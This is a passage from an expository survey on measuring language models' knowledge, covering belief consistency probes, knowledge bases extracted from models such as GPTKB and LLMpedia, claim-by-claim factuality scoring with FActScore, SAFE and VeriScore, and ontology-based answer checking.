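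Part of this gap probably comes from the method. When the weights predict the wrong choice, they also point to an attribute that favours the wrong option, which the model is unlikely to name. If the attribute from the weights never matched the one the model named in those cases, the two matched in about 76% of the rest. Models still often acted on one priority and reported another. Acting on p is therefore not simply a stricter version of asserting it, since a model can act on p without asserting it.

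Negation is a simpler test. The probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to 1, and Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, found clear failures when they checked this on 480 pairs of statements about how two sentences relate or what medical studies show. When they took the probability from the first word of Qwen3.8-27B's answer, the sum was off by 0.293 on average, and the model rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 pairs. When they asked the same model to write down its probabilities, the sum was off by only 0.122. For Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, it was off by 0.064. The researchers had switched off Qwen's step-by-step reasoning, and Qwen is smaller than the leading models, so these failures are compatible with Smolin and Wilder's results.

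A belief can also be strong in isolation and fragile in company. A model may consider "Oslo is in Norway" very likely but also find "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, define the stability of a belief p as

γ(p) = the share of statements x, among those the model does not reject, for which Pr(p | x) > t

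where t is the lowest probability at which the model still counts as believing something. They estimated these probabilities with probes, small programs that read a model's internal state. Across 12 models, typical stability was 0.88 for the locations of cities but only 0.71 for which drugs treat which conditions. When a user kept challenging the models, less stable beliefs shifted more than equally probable but more stable ones in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. A model's first answer about a drug may therefore sound as sure as its answer about Paris and give way sooner.

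### The same tests for a stored triple

The triple "aspirin, is a, NSAID" passes the first test because the same query returns it every time until somebody edits it. It also has the uniformity that Herrmann and Levinstein look for, since a program reads triples about drugs and cities the same way.

Paraphrase is less straightforward, because a search for "acetylsalicylic acid" finds facts stored under "aspirin" only if somebody has merged the two names. If a language model translates users' questions into queries, the answers can again depend on the wording.

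The reversal curse doesn't arise with triples, because a program can look up the same triple from either end. To get from "mother of" to "child of", the program needs an axiom that connects the two relations. A complete reasoner also derives everything that follows from p and the axioms in the knowledge base, which no language model in these studies does reliably.

A triple has no advantage over a model's weights in accuracy or use, because it can be false and the hospital's software may never query it.

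## Writing out a model's knowledge as a knowledge base

A test such as LAMA can only reveal what a model has learned about the relations its designers thought to ask about. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) call this problem *availability bias* in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*. They take the term from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who studied people's tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind.

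Asking a model for an overview of its knowledge doesn't help much. When Ghosh and colleagues asked ChatGPT how many individual people it knows, it gave a range from millions to billions. Open-ended prompts about particular subjects work better. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) uses prompts such as "Tell me everything you know about M.L. King" for 10,000 subjects and checks the resulting statements. These prompts don't specify which facts to return, but the testers still choose the subjects.

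Hu and colleagues let the model choose the subjects too. They questioned GPT-4o-mini systematically and stored its answers as a knowledge base, a process called *materialisation*. The result, GPTKB, contains 84,000 triples about art styles and 24,000 about hobbies, and Wikidata has no relation for either.

### From one name to 101 million triples

The process starts from a single name, the *seed*. Hu and colleagues chose Vannevar Bush, an American engineer who imagined a system of linked documents in 1945. The process then has five steps:

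- The model receives the name and returns what it knows about it as triples. At least one triple must give the subject's class. The prompt also relates the expected number of triples to how well known the subject is, because without this guidance the number hardly varied between subjects.
- The model picks out the names among the objects of these triples, such as "MIT". Without this step, early versions drifted into translations and other facts about words.
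- Each new name joins a queue and later becomes a subject itself. The search is *breadth-first*, so it covers all the names one step from Bush before any that are two steps away. It reaches MIT in one step, Alan Turing in two and Kyoto in three.
- After the search, a program merges relations that differ only in wording, such as "isA" and "instanceOf", and does the same for classes.
- The model builds a taxonomy. It writes the top levels and then inserts the other classes one by one, starting with the most general. For each class, it moves down the tree for as long as one of the branches is a broader class.

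The merging program goes through the relations from the most to the least common. It compares each relation r with the more common ones and merges it into the most similar of them if their similarity exceeds a threshold:

t(r) = 1.4 × log f(r) / log f(max), but never below 0.75 or above 0.95

Here f(r) is the number of triples that use r, and f(max) is the number for the most common relation, about three million. A relation with 10,000 triples needs a similarity of about 0.86, while a rare one needs only 0.75. The lower threshold removes more duplicates among rare relations but makes false mergers more likely. The program reduced 788,000 relation names to 567,000, and 103,000 class names to 4,715.

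Duplicate entities were harder to remove, and Hu and colleagues tried to do so only for people. They merged two entries if they had the same birth date, similar names and at least 30% of their triples in common. Duplicate entries for rivers remained, so the Elbe appears under five names, three with a length of 1,094 km and two with 1,091 km.

Hu and colleagues stopped the search ten steps from the seed. By then they had tried 5.8 million names and received facts about 2.9 million. Producing the 101 million triples took 27 hours and cost $3,500 in fees, including trial runs. A later version using GPT-4.1 cost $14,000 and produced 100 million triples about 6.1 million things.

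The first version was cheap but not very reliable. To check it, Hu and colleagues gave a second language model five web search results for each of 1,000 sampled triples. The search results supported 31% of the triples and contradicted 7%, and most of the rest were only plausible. Some subjects were invented, such as a numbered series of characters called "Officer K.I.T.T.".

The format also limits what the process can find. The process could produce "aspirin, is a, NSAID", but it would probably never use "NSAID" as a subject, because "NSAID" is a class and not a name. Even if it did, the rule about NSAIDs and warfarin wouldn't fit into a single triple. A model could therefore contain all the knowledge needed to warn P, and still no reasoner could derive the warning from the resulting knowledge base.

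### What the GPT-4.1 version contains

Ghosh and colleagues sampled 100 triples at each distance from the seed and found about 75% of them correct. Subjects farther from the seed were less likely to have a Wikidata entry, but accuracy did not fall noticeably. The model's knowledge of obscure subjects was apparently about as reliable as its knowledge of famous ones, at least for the facts it stated.

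They also drew random triples until they had 50 that they could not verify as correct, and sorted these by the part at fault:

| Part at fault | Triples | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | 9 | A British army officer named John Stewart who died in 1811, and who did not exist |
| Relation | 9 | The television series *Connections* "has method" tt0078588, which is its number in the film database IMDb |
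| Object | 32 | Ohio's 7th congressional district has William McKinley, a US president who died in 1901, as its current representative |

Not all of these triples are false, since some subjects are too obscure or ambiguous to check. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the nine faulty relations to the merging program, which ran after the model had answered, so these probably aren't the model's errors. If the 50 triples are typical, the model itself was right in nearly 80% of cases.

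The knowledge base also rarely contains a relation in both directions. Only 16% of its spouse triples have a matching triple from the other spouse. The search may have missed the second spouse or stored that person under another name, so Ghosh and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 directly for 100 of the missing counterparts. It gave the right spouse in 9 cases, no answer in 13 and a wrong one in the rest. More than half of the nine correct answers were already in the knowledge base under a different form of the name. The model failed on most of these couples even when asked directly, as the reversal curse would predict.

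An axiom stating that "spouse" holds in both directions would let a reasoner add every missing reverse statement. GPTKB would then be a better source of facts about marriages, but it would reflect GPT-4.1's knowledge less accurately, because the model cannot produce most of the added statements.

The dates in the knowledge base show roughly when the model's training text ends. About 2.7 million triples contain a date, and their number falls steeply around June 2024, the cutoff that OpenAI reports. Most of the 232 deaths dated 2024 fall in the first months of the year. An outsider could estimate a model's cutoff this way when its developer doesn't publish one. The estimate may be slightly early, because people keep writing about events for years, so the training text always contains relatively little about the last months before the cutoff.

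### Comparing the 75% with an exam score

GPT-4.1 scores 90.2% on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam on academic subjects. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the model's factual accuracy is well below what such benchmarks suggest. But the MMLU score and their accuracy figure measure different things, and the gap between them has several possible causes.

Guessing explains only about three points of the fifteen-point gap. MMLU offers four options per question, so a model that knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest scores k + (1 − k)/4. A score of 90.2% then corresponds to a k of about 87%. Recognising the right answer among four is also easier than producing it without options, and MMLU covers subjects such as law and physics, while GPTKB covers films, villages and footballers.

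Another difference has the opposite effect. An exam penalises a model for every answer it doesn't know, but in GPTKB the model can leave a fact out. A cautious model can therefore be very accurate while revealing little. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) compared models for a new version of GPTKB. GPT-5-nano gave a median of 8 triples per subject, of which 86.5% were true. GPT-5.1, a much stronger model, gave a median of 47, of which 83.5% were true, so the smaller model looks at least as knowledgeable if judged on accuracy alone.

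So a reader of GPTKB will find a correct triple 75% of the time, but this doesn't show that MMLU exaggerates what GPT-4.1 knows. Testing that would require asking the model about the same facts in both forms.

### Does the model know more women than men?

The GPT-4.1 version of GPTKB has 196,000 triples with the gender "female" and 168,000 with "male", a ratio of 1.16. Ghosh and colleagues take this as a sign that OpenAI deliberately corrected for gender bias. They also asked ChatGPT whether it knows more males or more females, and marked its answer, "more males", as false.

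The ratio can't support this, because the knowledge base gives a gender for only about 22% of the people in it. If a knowledge base contained 600 men and 400 women, and gave the gender of 100 of the men and 120 of the women, it would also cover 22% of them. It would show 1.2 women for every man, although most of the people in it were men. A model could easily produce this pattern if its training text mentions gender mainly where it is unusual, as in "the first female judge".

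The first version of GPTKB shows this pattern. It has 15,000 "female" triples and 8,000 "male" ones, but when Hu and colleagues ran a program that guesses gender from first names, it classified more of the names as male (47%) than female (37%).

The ratio also depends on who is counted. The figure of 1.16 includes fictional characters, who are mostly male. GPTKB puts real people in two classes, "person" and "human", which mean the same thing but which the merging program failed to combine. The ratio is 1.31 for "person" and 0.88 for "human". In the newest version, which comes from a different model, men outnumber women by 70,000 to 34,000. The figure of 1.16 therefore describes what GPT-4.1 produced in reply to one prompt, and ChatGPT's answer may well have been right.

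The same caution applies to the geographic results. About 44% of the nationalities in the GPT-4.1 version belong to English-speaking countries, and only about 1% are Chinese. The training text probably explains much of this imbalance, but all the prompts were in English, and nobody has repeated the full search in Chinese.

### Whether the process ends, and whether it repeats

Hu and colleagues cut off their search after ten steps, so they couldn't tell whether it would have run out of names. In *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, Giordano and Razniewski (2025) tested this on three topics small enough to finish: ancient Babylon, the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory* and the DAX 40, an index of large German companies. They adapted the prompts to keep the model on the topic and ran the search with GPT-4.1-mini ten times per topic. All 30 runs ended without being cut off. The Babylon runs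 found about 1,670 names each, the DAX runs 274 and the sitcom runs 163.

Changing the seed made little difference, but changing the language did. Seven of ten languages ended, while the Italian, German and French runs were still going after 96 hours. They kept producing slight variants of names they already had, such as "the government of Elam" followed by "the government of Elam during the Babylonian period". The choice of model mattered even more:

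| Model (Babylon) | Runs that ended | Average time | Average number of names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 of 10 | 3 hours | 1,670 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2 of 2 | 1 hour | 960 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2 of 2 | 1 hour | 737 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0 of 2 | stopped at 96 hours | 440,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 of 2 | stopped at 96 hours | 190,000 |
| Teuken 7B | 0 of 2 | stopped at 96 hours | 5,199 |

The large numbers in the lower half don't mean that those models know more about Babylon. Llama 4 Scout invented Wikidata-style identifiers and drifted off topic to the Central Bank of Iraq, founded in 1947. Teuken kept repeating one syllable at the end of a king's name, and each repetition counted as a new name. The size of a knowledge base is therefore a poor measure of a model's knowledge unless somebody also checks the entries.

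Even the runs that ended did not produce the same knowledge base twice. For each pair of runs, Giordano and Razniewski divided the number of names found in both by the number of different names found in either. The average was 0.33 for Babylon, 0.41 for the sitcom and 0.51 for the DAX. For two runs of equal size, 0.33 means that about half of one run's names recur exactly in the other, and 0.51 means about two thirds. If names with nearly the same meaning also count as matches, between 58% and 69% recur. The runs differed even though the model's randomness setting was zero throughout, the value meant to give the most predictable output.

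Well-known names recur most reliably. In the Babylon runs, the overlap was 0.51 for the quarter of names with the most statements in Wikidata and 0.22 for names missing from Wikidata. So a name that appears in every run is fairly safe evidence of what the model holds, while an obscure name from a single run could have appeared by chance.

The facts a model returns about a single subject also vary between runs. Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini about Vannevar Bush 100 times. The 52 runs with the shortest lists returned about 21 triples each, but together they contained 79 different triples, some of them paraphrases. A knowledge base built by asking the model once per subject records only one such list. Giordano and Razniewski found that combining several runs made the result much more stable, but each additional run costs as much as the first.

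### A million encyclopedia articles

Most people read a model's knowledge as prose, so *LLMpedia* (2026) applies the same procedure to whole encyclopedia articles and takes the next subjects from their links. GPT-5-mini wrote about a million articles, and DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B wrote about 120,000 each, all without looking anything up.

To check GPT-5-mini's work, the researchers sampled 1,000 of its articles at random. Wikipedia covered the subjects of only 567. A second model split these articles into single claims and compared each with Wikipedia, which supported 68.4% of the claims and contradicted 1.2%. It could neither support nor contradict the other 30.5%. The results depend strongly on the distance from the seed, which was again Vannevar Bush:

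| Steps from the seed | Subjects found in Wikipedia | Supported | Contradicted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 84% | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% |
| 6 | 51% | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |

*LLMpedia* concludes that the model does not make more false claims about obscure subjects, and that the evidence doesn't cover everything the model knows. The table is equally compatible with the model inventing more details about those subjects, since an invented detail about a little-known village is the kind of claim that Wikipedia neither supports nor contradicts. Saeed and Razniewski (2026) are more careful in *LLMPEDIA*, a paper about the project's website, where they write that the undecided claims could be rare knowledge or plausible inventions. The true share of correct claims could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%.

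This also weakens *LLMpedia*'s own comparison with MMLU, on which GPT-5-mini scores more than 21 points higher. Undecided claims account for almost the whole gap. If two thirds of them turned out to be true, the gap would nearly disappear.

The three models started from the same seed, but when each collection had 120,000 articles, only 7.3% of the subjects appeared in all three. *LLMpedia* attributes this to real differences in the models' knowledge. That is probably part of the explanation, but all three collections are unfinished. Two models with knowledge of the same million subjects could reach them in a different order, and their first 120,000 would then overlap very little. Saeed and Razniewski point out that the edge of a collection marks where the run stopped rather than the limit of the model's knowledge, and that an omitted fact is no evidence that the model lacks it.

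What a model writes also depends on the role it is given. For some topics, the researchers told the models to write as a left-leaning, neutral or conservative editor. On Dutch colonisation in Southeast Asia, the left-leaning articles used words such as "plunder" and "exploitation" far more often than the conservative ones, which contained more about development. The share of correct claims hardly changed with the role. A reader who had only one of these encyclopedias could check its claims and still get a misleading idea of the model's knowledge of the period.

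### Keeping two Munichs apart

The early versions of GPTKB identify a thing by its name alone. They therefore merge different things that share a name, such as the city of Munich and Steven Spielberg's film *Munich*, and list "New York City" and "The Big Apple" as separate things.

GPTKB 2.0, which Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski published in August 2026, gives each thing its own number, a short description and a list of alternative names. GPT-5.1 supplied the triples and descriptions, while the cheaper GPT-5-mini recognised names and decided which belonged together. Suppose the model has just produced the triple "Mathieu Amalric, notable work, Munich", and the knowledge base already contains the city:

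- A search program finds the five existing entries with the most similar names.
- GPT-5-mini receives the new triple and the descriptions of these entries. It can choose one of them, answer that none fits, or answer that it is unsure. Since an actor's notable work is unlikely to be a city, it should answer that none fits.
- GPT-5.1 writes a description of the new thing from the triple, in this case a film.
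- A second search looks only at entries with exactly the same name and compares descriptions. This catches cases where the first search returned too few of the candidates, as with "Faculty of Law", a name that 309 different entries share.
- If there is still no match, the film gets its own number.

When the model later supplies facts about the film, the prompt includes the description so that the model doesn't return facts about the city. If two programs processed "Munich" for the first time at the same moment, both would create an entry, so the system delays names it has seldom seen until it has settled the first case.

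The finished knowledge base, GPTKB 2.0, has 38.4 million triples about 1.6 million things, and took 70 days and $6,992 to build. It merges 2.3 million different names and distinguishes about 132,000 things that share a name with something else. A comparison version that used only names listed 365 members of the eurozone, while GPTKB 2.0 lists 30 and the real number is 21. When Hu and colleagues checked samples by hand, merging different names was the least accurate step, with 9 of 100 decisions wrong.

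People judged 94.5% of 200 sampled triples to be true. This is well above the 75% for GPT-4.1, but the new judges had the descriptions to help them. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) report in *GPTKB 2.0* that a language model judging 1,000 triples found 92.8% true with descriptions and only 80.0% without. Without a description, "Munich, release year, 2005" looks like nonsense to a judge who thinks of the city instead of the film. Since the earlier versions have no descriptions, 80% is the fairer figure to compare with 75%, and part of the remaining difference may come from cleaner processing instead of better knowledge.

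### Which of the five questions it answers

Materialisation is most useful for inspecting the content of a model's knowledge. A person can search GPTKB for every statement the model generated about aspirin, or count statements about a million people. But the list is a lower bound on the model's knowledge, because it contains only what one model generated in one language, in reply to one prompt, and in the form of triples. That form can be awkward because a triple links only two items, and in GPTKB 2.0 the model created relations such as "distanceToDresden" to fit in a third.

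The GPTKB 2.0 website offers "provenance" for every fact. A visitor can see the path from Vannevar Bush to the entry, the triple that introduced it and the candidates that GPT-5-mini rejected. This is a good record of how the knowledge base was built, but it does not include the text from which GPT-5.1 learned the fact, and Hu and colleagues cannot supply that from the model's answers. The triples have no references, so a pharmacist who doubts one has to look for evidence elsewhere.

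How the model derives its answers also remains hidden. A reasoner can draw conclusions from the stored triples and justify them, but those justifications explain the reasoner's conclusions, not the model's. They also inherit the taxonomy's errors. In the first GPTKB, a second language model judged only 64% of the links between classes and broader classes to be correct. If the errors are independent, a conclusion that needs three such links would have all three correct only about a quarter of the time.

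Gaps are visible but hard to interpret. If "aspirin, is a, NSAID" is missing, the model may lack the fact, may have left it out of a short list, or may have stored it under another name, or the search may have stopped too soon. The remedy is to ask the model about the missing fact directly, as Ghosh and colleagues did for spouses. A knowledge base of this kind is therefore a good source of further questions, including ones that no test author had thought of.

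A knowledge base extracted from a model can't settle whether the model uses the facts it stated, because the model never consults the knowledge base. If an editor deletes the aspirin triple from GPTKB 2.0, GPT-5.1 will answer questions exactly as before. One can still treat each triple as a prediction about the model's behaviour. For example, someone could give GPT-5.1 descriptions of patients whose safety depends on facts about drug classes, and count how often its advice agrees with the triples stating those facts.

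## Checking a model's text claim by claim

Saeed and Razniewski audited LLMpedia claim by claim, applying information extraction to a model's output. The same method works on any text that states facts, including an answer a patient might read.

### From a paragraph to a score

Suppose a model writes: "Aspirin is an NSAID, like naproxen. It relieves pain, fever and swelling. Warfarin prevents blood clots. Taking aspirin with it does not raise the risk of bleeding." A checker then works in four steps:

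- It splits the text into claims. The first sentence contains two, and each of the others contains one.
- It rewrites each claim so that a reader can understand it alone. The first "it" becomes "aspirin" and the second becomes "warfarin".
- It searches a source for passages about each claim.
- It labels the claim supported, refuted or unverifiable, depending on whether the passages confirm it, contradict it or do neither.

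The labels depend on the source:

| Claim | Against a medical encyclopedia | Against the two-sentence leaflet |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Aspirin is an NSAID | supported | supported |
| 2. Naproxen is an NSAID | supported | unverifiable |
| 3. Aspirin relieves pain, fever and swelling | supported | unverifiable |
| 4. Warfarin prevents blood clots | supported | unverifiable |
| 5. Taking aspirin with warfarin does not raise the risk of bleeding | refuted | refuted |

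The share of supported claims is 4/5 = 0.80 against the encyclopedia and 1/5 = 0.20 against the leaflet. The one refuted claim could harm P, but it counts no more in this score than the claim about naproxen.

### FActScore

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, turned this share into a widely used measure. For an answer y, let A(y) be its list of claims and C the source:

f(y) = (number of claims in A(y) that C supports) / (number of claims in A(y))

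A model's FActScore is the average share of claims in its responses that the source supports, taken over all the prompts it answers. The formula assumes that nobody can dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues tested biographies against Wikipedia because that combination roughly meets these assumptions.

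Human annotators checked biographies of 183 people. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and Perplexity, which searches the web, 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. These figures are for products from early 2023. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports about 94.5% for GPT-4o on 100-word biographies from the same list of names, although its checker also accepted evidence from outside Wikipedia.

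Two scoring rules had a large effect on the 2023 results. FActScore ignores refusals, and ChatGPT declined 14% of requests. If each refusal had counted as zero, ChatGPT's lead over InstructGPT would have shrunk from 16 points to 8. FActScore also counts irrelevant claims as unsupported. Without those claims, Perplexity would have scored about 85%.

Human checking cost $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also automated it. For each of the three systems, at least one version of their program came within two points of the score from human checking, but the program was less reliable on individual claims. If it wrongly accepts ten claims and wrongly rejects ten others, the errors cancel out and the score is still correct.

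### SAFE, VeriScore and Claimify

Later methods changed parts of this procedure. SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), from 2024, replaced Wikipedia with Google Search and added steps to rewrite vague claims and remove irrelevant ones. By default it sends five search queries per claim, and Zhao and colleagues found that checking one answer took almost 29 minutes and cost $0.49.

VeriScore (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) extracts only verifiable claims, which describe an event or a state in enough detail to identify it, whereas FActScore and SAFE extract every claim, including opinions such as "I am 1000% better". Three raters preferred VeriScore's lists of claims to SAFE's 93% of the time. Researchers still use VeriScore, for example with GPT-5 in *Only Say What You Know* (2026).

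*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) introduces Claimify, which deals with ambiguity. For example, a text might state that AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B. This could mean that AI advanced both fields at each company, or one field at each. Claimify checks the surrounding text for clues and drops the sentence if they don't settle the meaning.

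An extracted claim can also seem clear even though it has lost important context. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a podcast about electric cars in which John Smith supports government regulation. A checker that extracts only "John Smith supports government regulations" might find that he opposes AI regulation and wrongly refute the claim.

The comparison covered 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot and used GPT-4o throughout. About 99% of the claims from both Claimify and VeriScore followed from the original text, compared with 97% for SAFE. But VeriScore captured only 56% of the verifiable details, while Claimify and SAFE captured about 87%. SAFE also extracted most of the unverifiable details, while Claimify left most of them out. VeriScore thus avoids bad claims partly by leaving out verifiable details, and any errors in those details can't lower the text's score.

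### Agreement with human judges

Zhao and colleagues had three people check 786 claims from biographies, with access to the whole web. The majority verdict matched FActScore's on 70% of the claims and SAFE's on 84%. The researchers' own method, BAFE, matched it on 89%, at about a seventh of SAFE's cost. BAFE checks Wikipedia first and searches the web only for claims that Wikipedia doesn't support.

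FActScore's figure is low mainly because it checks claims against a single Wikipedia page. For example, it rejected the true claim that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate* because the page about the actor Lanny Flaherty doesn't mention this. *MAD-Fact* (2025) reports that in an earlier test, SAFE agreed with crowd workers on 72% of claims and was judged correct in 76 of 100 sampled disagreements, so crowd workers are not a perfect standard either.

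*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports the newest figures for VeriScore. VeriScore agreed with the annotators' consensus on 84% of claims, while the annotators agreed with each other on 78%. On claims where both annotators agreed, 97% of VeriScore's acceptances were correct, but only 65% of its rejections were. Roughly a third of its rejections were *false alarms*, correct claims flagged as wrong. A user can mostly rely on a verdict of "supported", but should treat a rejection as a reason to look more closely.

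Researchers can also test a checker by inserting errors into a text and seeing whether the score falls. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) does this, and cites an earlier test in which measures based on shared words sometimes gave higher scores to the more heavily corrupted summaries.

### The same text, split differently

A score also depends on how finely the checker splits the text. Claim 3 could become three claims: aspirin relieves pain, aspirin relieves fever, and aspirin relieves swelling. The answer about P's drugs then has six true claims and one false one, and its score rises from 0.80 to 6/7, or about 0.86, although the text hasn't changed. In general, if T of N claims are true, splitting one true claim into k true ones gives

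(T + k − 1) / (N + k − 1)

This gets closer to 1 as k grows. Splitting the false claim into three false ones instead lowers the result to 4/7, or about 0.57.

No rule determines how finely to split a text into claims. Metropolitansky and Larson show that one could keep splitting "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" until reaching "California exists". In their comparison, VeriScore extracted about 7,400 claims from a collection of answers, while another method, DnD, extracted about 27,700 from the same collection. VeriScore's count is lower partly because it skips unverifiable content.

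The splitting is usually accurate. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked 410 claims by hand and found that one misstated the original text and 13 were unclear without their context. *VetScore* (2026), which checks answers about animal health, found problems in 11 of 120 splits. Correcting them changed the affected scores by 0.07 on average, or by 0.006 when averaged over all 120. But these studies measured the effect of mistakes, and claim 3 can be split in two ways that are both correct. Anyone comparing two models should therefore use the same splitter for both and publish the lists of claims. Even then, a model that writes many short facts may have an advantage.

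### True claims that add nothing

A model can raise its score by adding obvious truths. *Core* (2024) points out that a biography of Joe Biden that repeats "Biden is a human" ten times would get a perfect score. To prevent this, it counts only informative claims that don't repeat one another.

VeriScore is meant to reward useful detail, so it combines precision with a form of recall. If S is the number of supported claims and K is the typical number of claims in answers to similar prompts, recall is S/K, capped at 1. This penalises very short answers but doesn't prevent padding. If K is 8, the answer about P's drugs has a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.50, so its F1 is about 0.62. Adding four trivial but true claims raises precision to 8/9, recall to 1 and F1 to about 0.94.

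Padding matters more when developers use such scores to train models. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), which trains a model with a reward for factuality, therefore also measures whether answers are helpful. Another option is to filter out irrelevant claims. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, such a filter lowered the precision of methods that produce long answers by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on more general prompts. These drops are upper limits, because only 55% of the claims the filter removed were irrelevant.

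### True claims arranged to mislead

A text can also mislead when every claim a checker would extract from it is true. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives an example in which Mike is violent towards Amy, she leaves him, and she later goes out with John. If a writer mentions first that Amy went out with John, that seems to have provoked the violence.

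Zheng and colleagues built a test from 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. GPT-4o-mini split each summary into events, a program shuffled them, and the model wrote a continuous story with the events in the new order. In nearly all of the 200 stories that people checked, the events were intact but the overall meaning had changed.

The researchers then measured how often a checker scored a truthful summary above a misleading one, where 50% is chance. FActScore reached 50.5%, and GPT-4o-mini reached 64.2% when it compared the whole summary with the source. The researchers' own method, DoveScore, checks single events and also compares their order, but it reached only 65.3%. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, so stronger models may do better. A language model wrote the misleading summaries, and people who want to deceive may use other techniques.

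These stories imply a false order of events. A splitter that kept "Mike became violent after Amy went out with John" as one claim would give the checker something to refute. Omissions are harder to catch. Suppose a model tells P that aspirin relieves pain, that pharmacies sell it without a prescription and that many people on warfarin have joint pain. Every claim is true and the score is 1.0, but P may decide to take aspirin because the model left out that combining it with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding.

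Min and colleagues warn that their measure may not suit text with intentional or implicit deception. *DECOR* (2026), a method for auditing deception, rates falsehood separately from accounts that are technically true but incomplete, and from wording that obscures what something really is. To notice omissions, a checker has to know what the reader needs, and can't learn that from a list of the text's claims.

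### Claims that the source doesn't mention

A claim that is missing from the source may still be true. Song and colleagues had people compare 320 claims with Google results. The results supported 55% of the claims and contradicted only 2.8%, leaving about 42% undecided. One claim was that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. It was undecided because none of the search results included both stuffed tigers and the Meiji era.

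FActScore puts refuted and undecided claims in the same category, and so does VeriScore when it calculates its score. Only a report that counts supported, refuted and undecided claims separately shows how uncertain the share of true claims is. As with LLMpedia, the undecided claims in Song and colleagues' sample leave a wide range. Anywhere from 55% to about 97% of the claims could be true, if the search results were correct.

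A wider search can settle some of the undecided claims, so BAFE searches the web when Wikipedia has no support for a claim. Leaving undecided claims out of the score would let a model improve its score by replacing checkable errors with statements that nobody can check.

### Text or triples as the source

A checker can also convert each claim into a triple and look it up in a knowledge base. Text covers more than a knowledge base because it includes many facts that never reach one and can express conditions, reasons and exceptions. In an example from Song and colleagues, a championship victory "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation as a martial artist. Separate triples could confirm the victory and the reputation but not the connection between them. *TriQua* (2026) reduces this problem by attaching qualifiers to triples. For example, "NSAIDs, raise, bleeding risk" could carry the condition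 "in patients on warfarin".

Triples are less ambiguous once the checker has linked each name to an entry, but a wrong link can produce a confident wrong verdict, for instance if the checker looks up the film *Munich* for a claim about the city. Claims left as text remain vague, so the judge has to interpret each one.

Triples are also easier to audit. A program can repeat the lookup exactly and recognise duplicates, and a reasoner can check the triple against an ontology. Anyone can read a text passage, but a person or a language model has to judge whether it supports the claim. For an answer about P, a sensible compromise is to look up drug classes as triples and check warnings against the full text of a guideline.

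### Why the model wrote a claim

A "supported" label, like an exact quotation, shows that a claim matches a source, not that the model used that source. Even the citations in an answer may be of little help in judging which sentences are supported. Min and colleagues found that Perplexity gave citations for 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones.

Researchers can still use the scores to investigate causes by changing something and measuring the effect. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-4o's precision on biographies fell from about 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500. To test whether early mistakes cause later ones, they put an error into the first sentence and had the model continue. Precision in the rest of the text was 91.2%, compared with 90.8% without the error. They conclude that precision falls mainly because the model runs out of facts it has learned well.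 This explains a trend across many answers, but not why the model made a particular claim. A checker would refute the claim that aspirin is safe with warfarin in the same way whether the model had learned it from a bad web page or made it up to complete the paragraph.

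## Checking a model's answers against an ontology

When a claim checker's source is an ontology instead of a text, a reasoner can do part of the checking. *Improving the Accuracy of Black-Box Language Models with Ontologies* (Monti, Kutz and colleagues, 2024) outlines the procedure. A program translates the model's answer into a logical statement, adds it to the ontology and its facts, and uses a reasoner to check whether the whole is still consistent. If it isn't, the program puts the conflicting axioms into words and sends them to the model as an objection.

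The answer "P is not at raised risk of bleeding" contradicts P's six statements, so the model would get an objection listing them. "P also takes ibuprofen" contradicts none of them and would pass even if it were false. *Enhancing Large Language Models through Neuro-Symbolic Integration and Ontological Reasoning* (2025) uses the same design and counts every consistent answer as validated, so its method would also approve the claim about ibuprofen.

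Monti and colleagues propose a roadmap but report no experiment. *Building Trustworthy AI* (Al Machot, Horsch and Ullah, 2024) describes uses in healthcare and battery design but does not test them. Researchers have better measurements of a related check, which tests a database query that the model has written.

### From a question to a query

SPARQL is the standard language for searching knowledge graphs. A simple query is a triple with a gap, which a question mark labels:

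SELECT ?d WHERE { P takes ?d }

This query returns everything that P takes. Language models can write such queries, so a doctor can ask in plain English. The results come from the database, but the query may not match the doctor's question.

An ontology can expose some of these mistakes. A program checks the query against the ontology's domain, *range* and disjointness axioms. Range axioms restrict the objects of a relation, as domain axioms restrict its subjects. If the query violates any of these axioms, the program flags the query, and the model can then revise its answer.

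Orzechowski and colleagues illustrate this with an invented ontology. In it, only persons have a birth date, a birthplace links a person to a place, and no person is a city. The data include Dublin's population and the fact that it is a city, but the ontology doesn't declare the relation "population".

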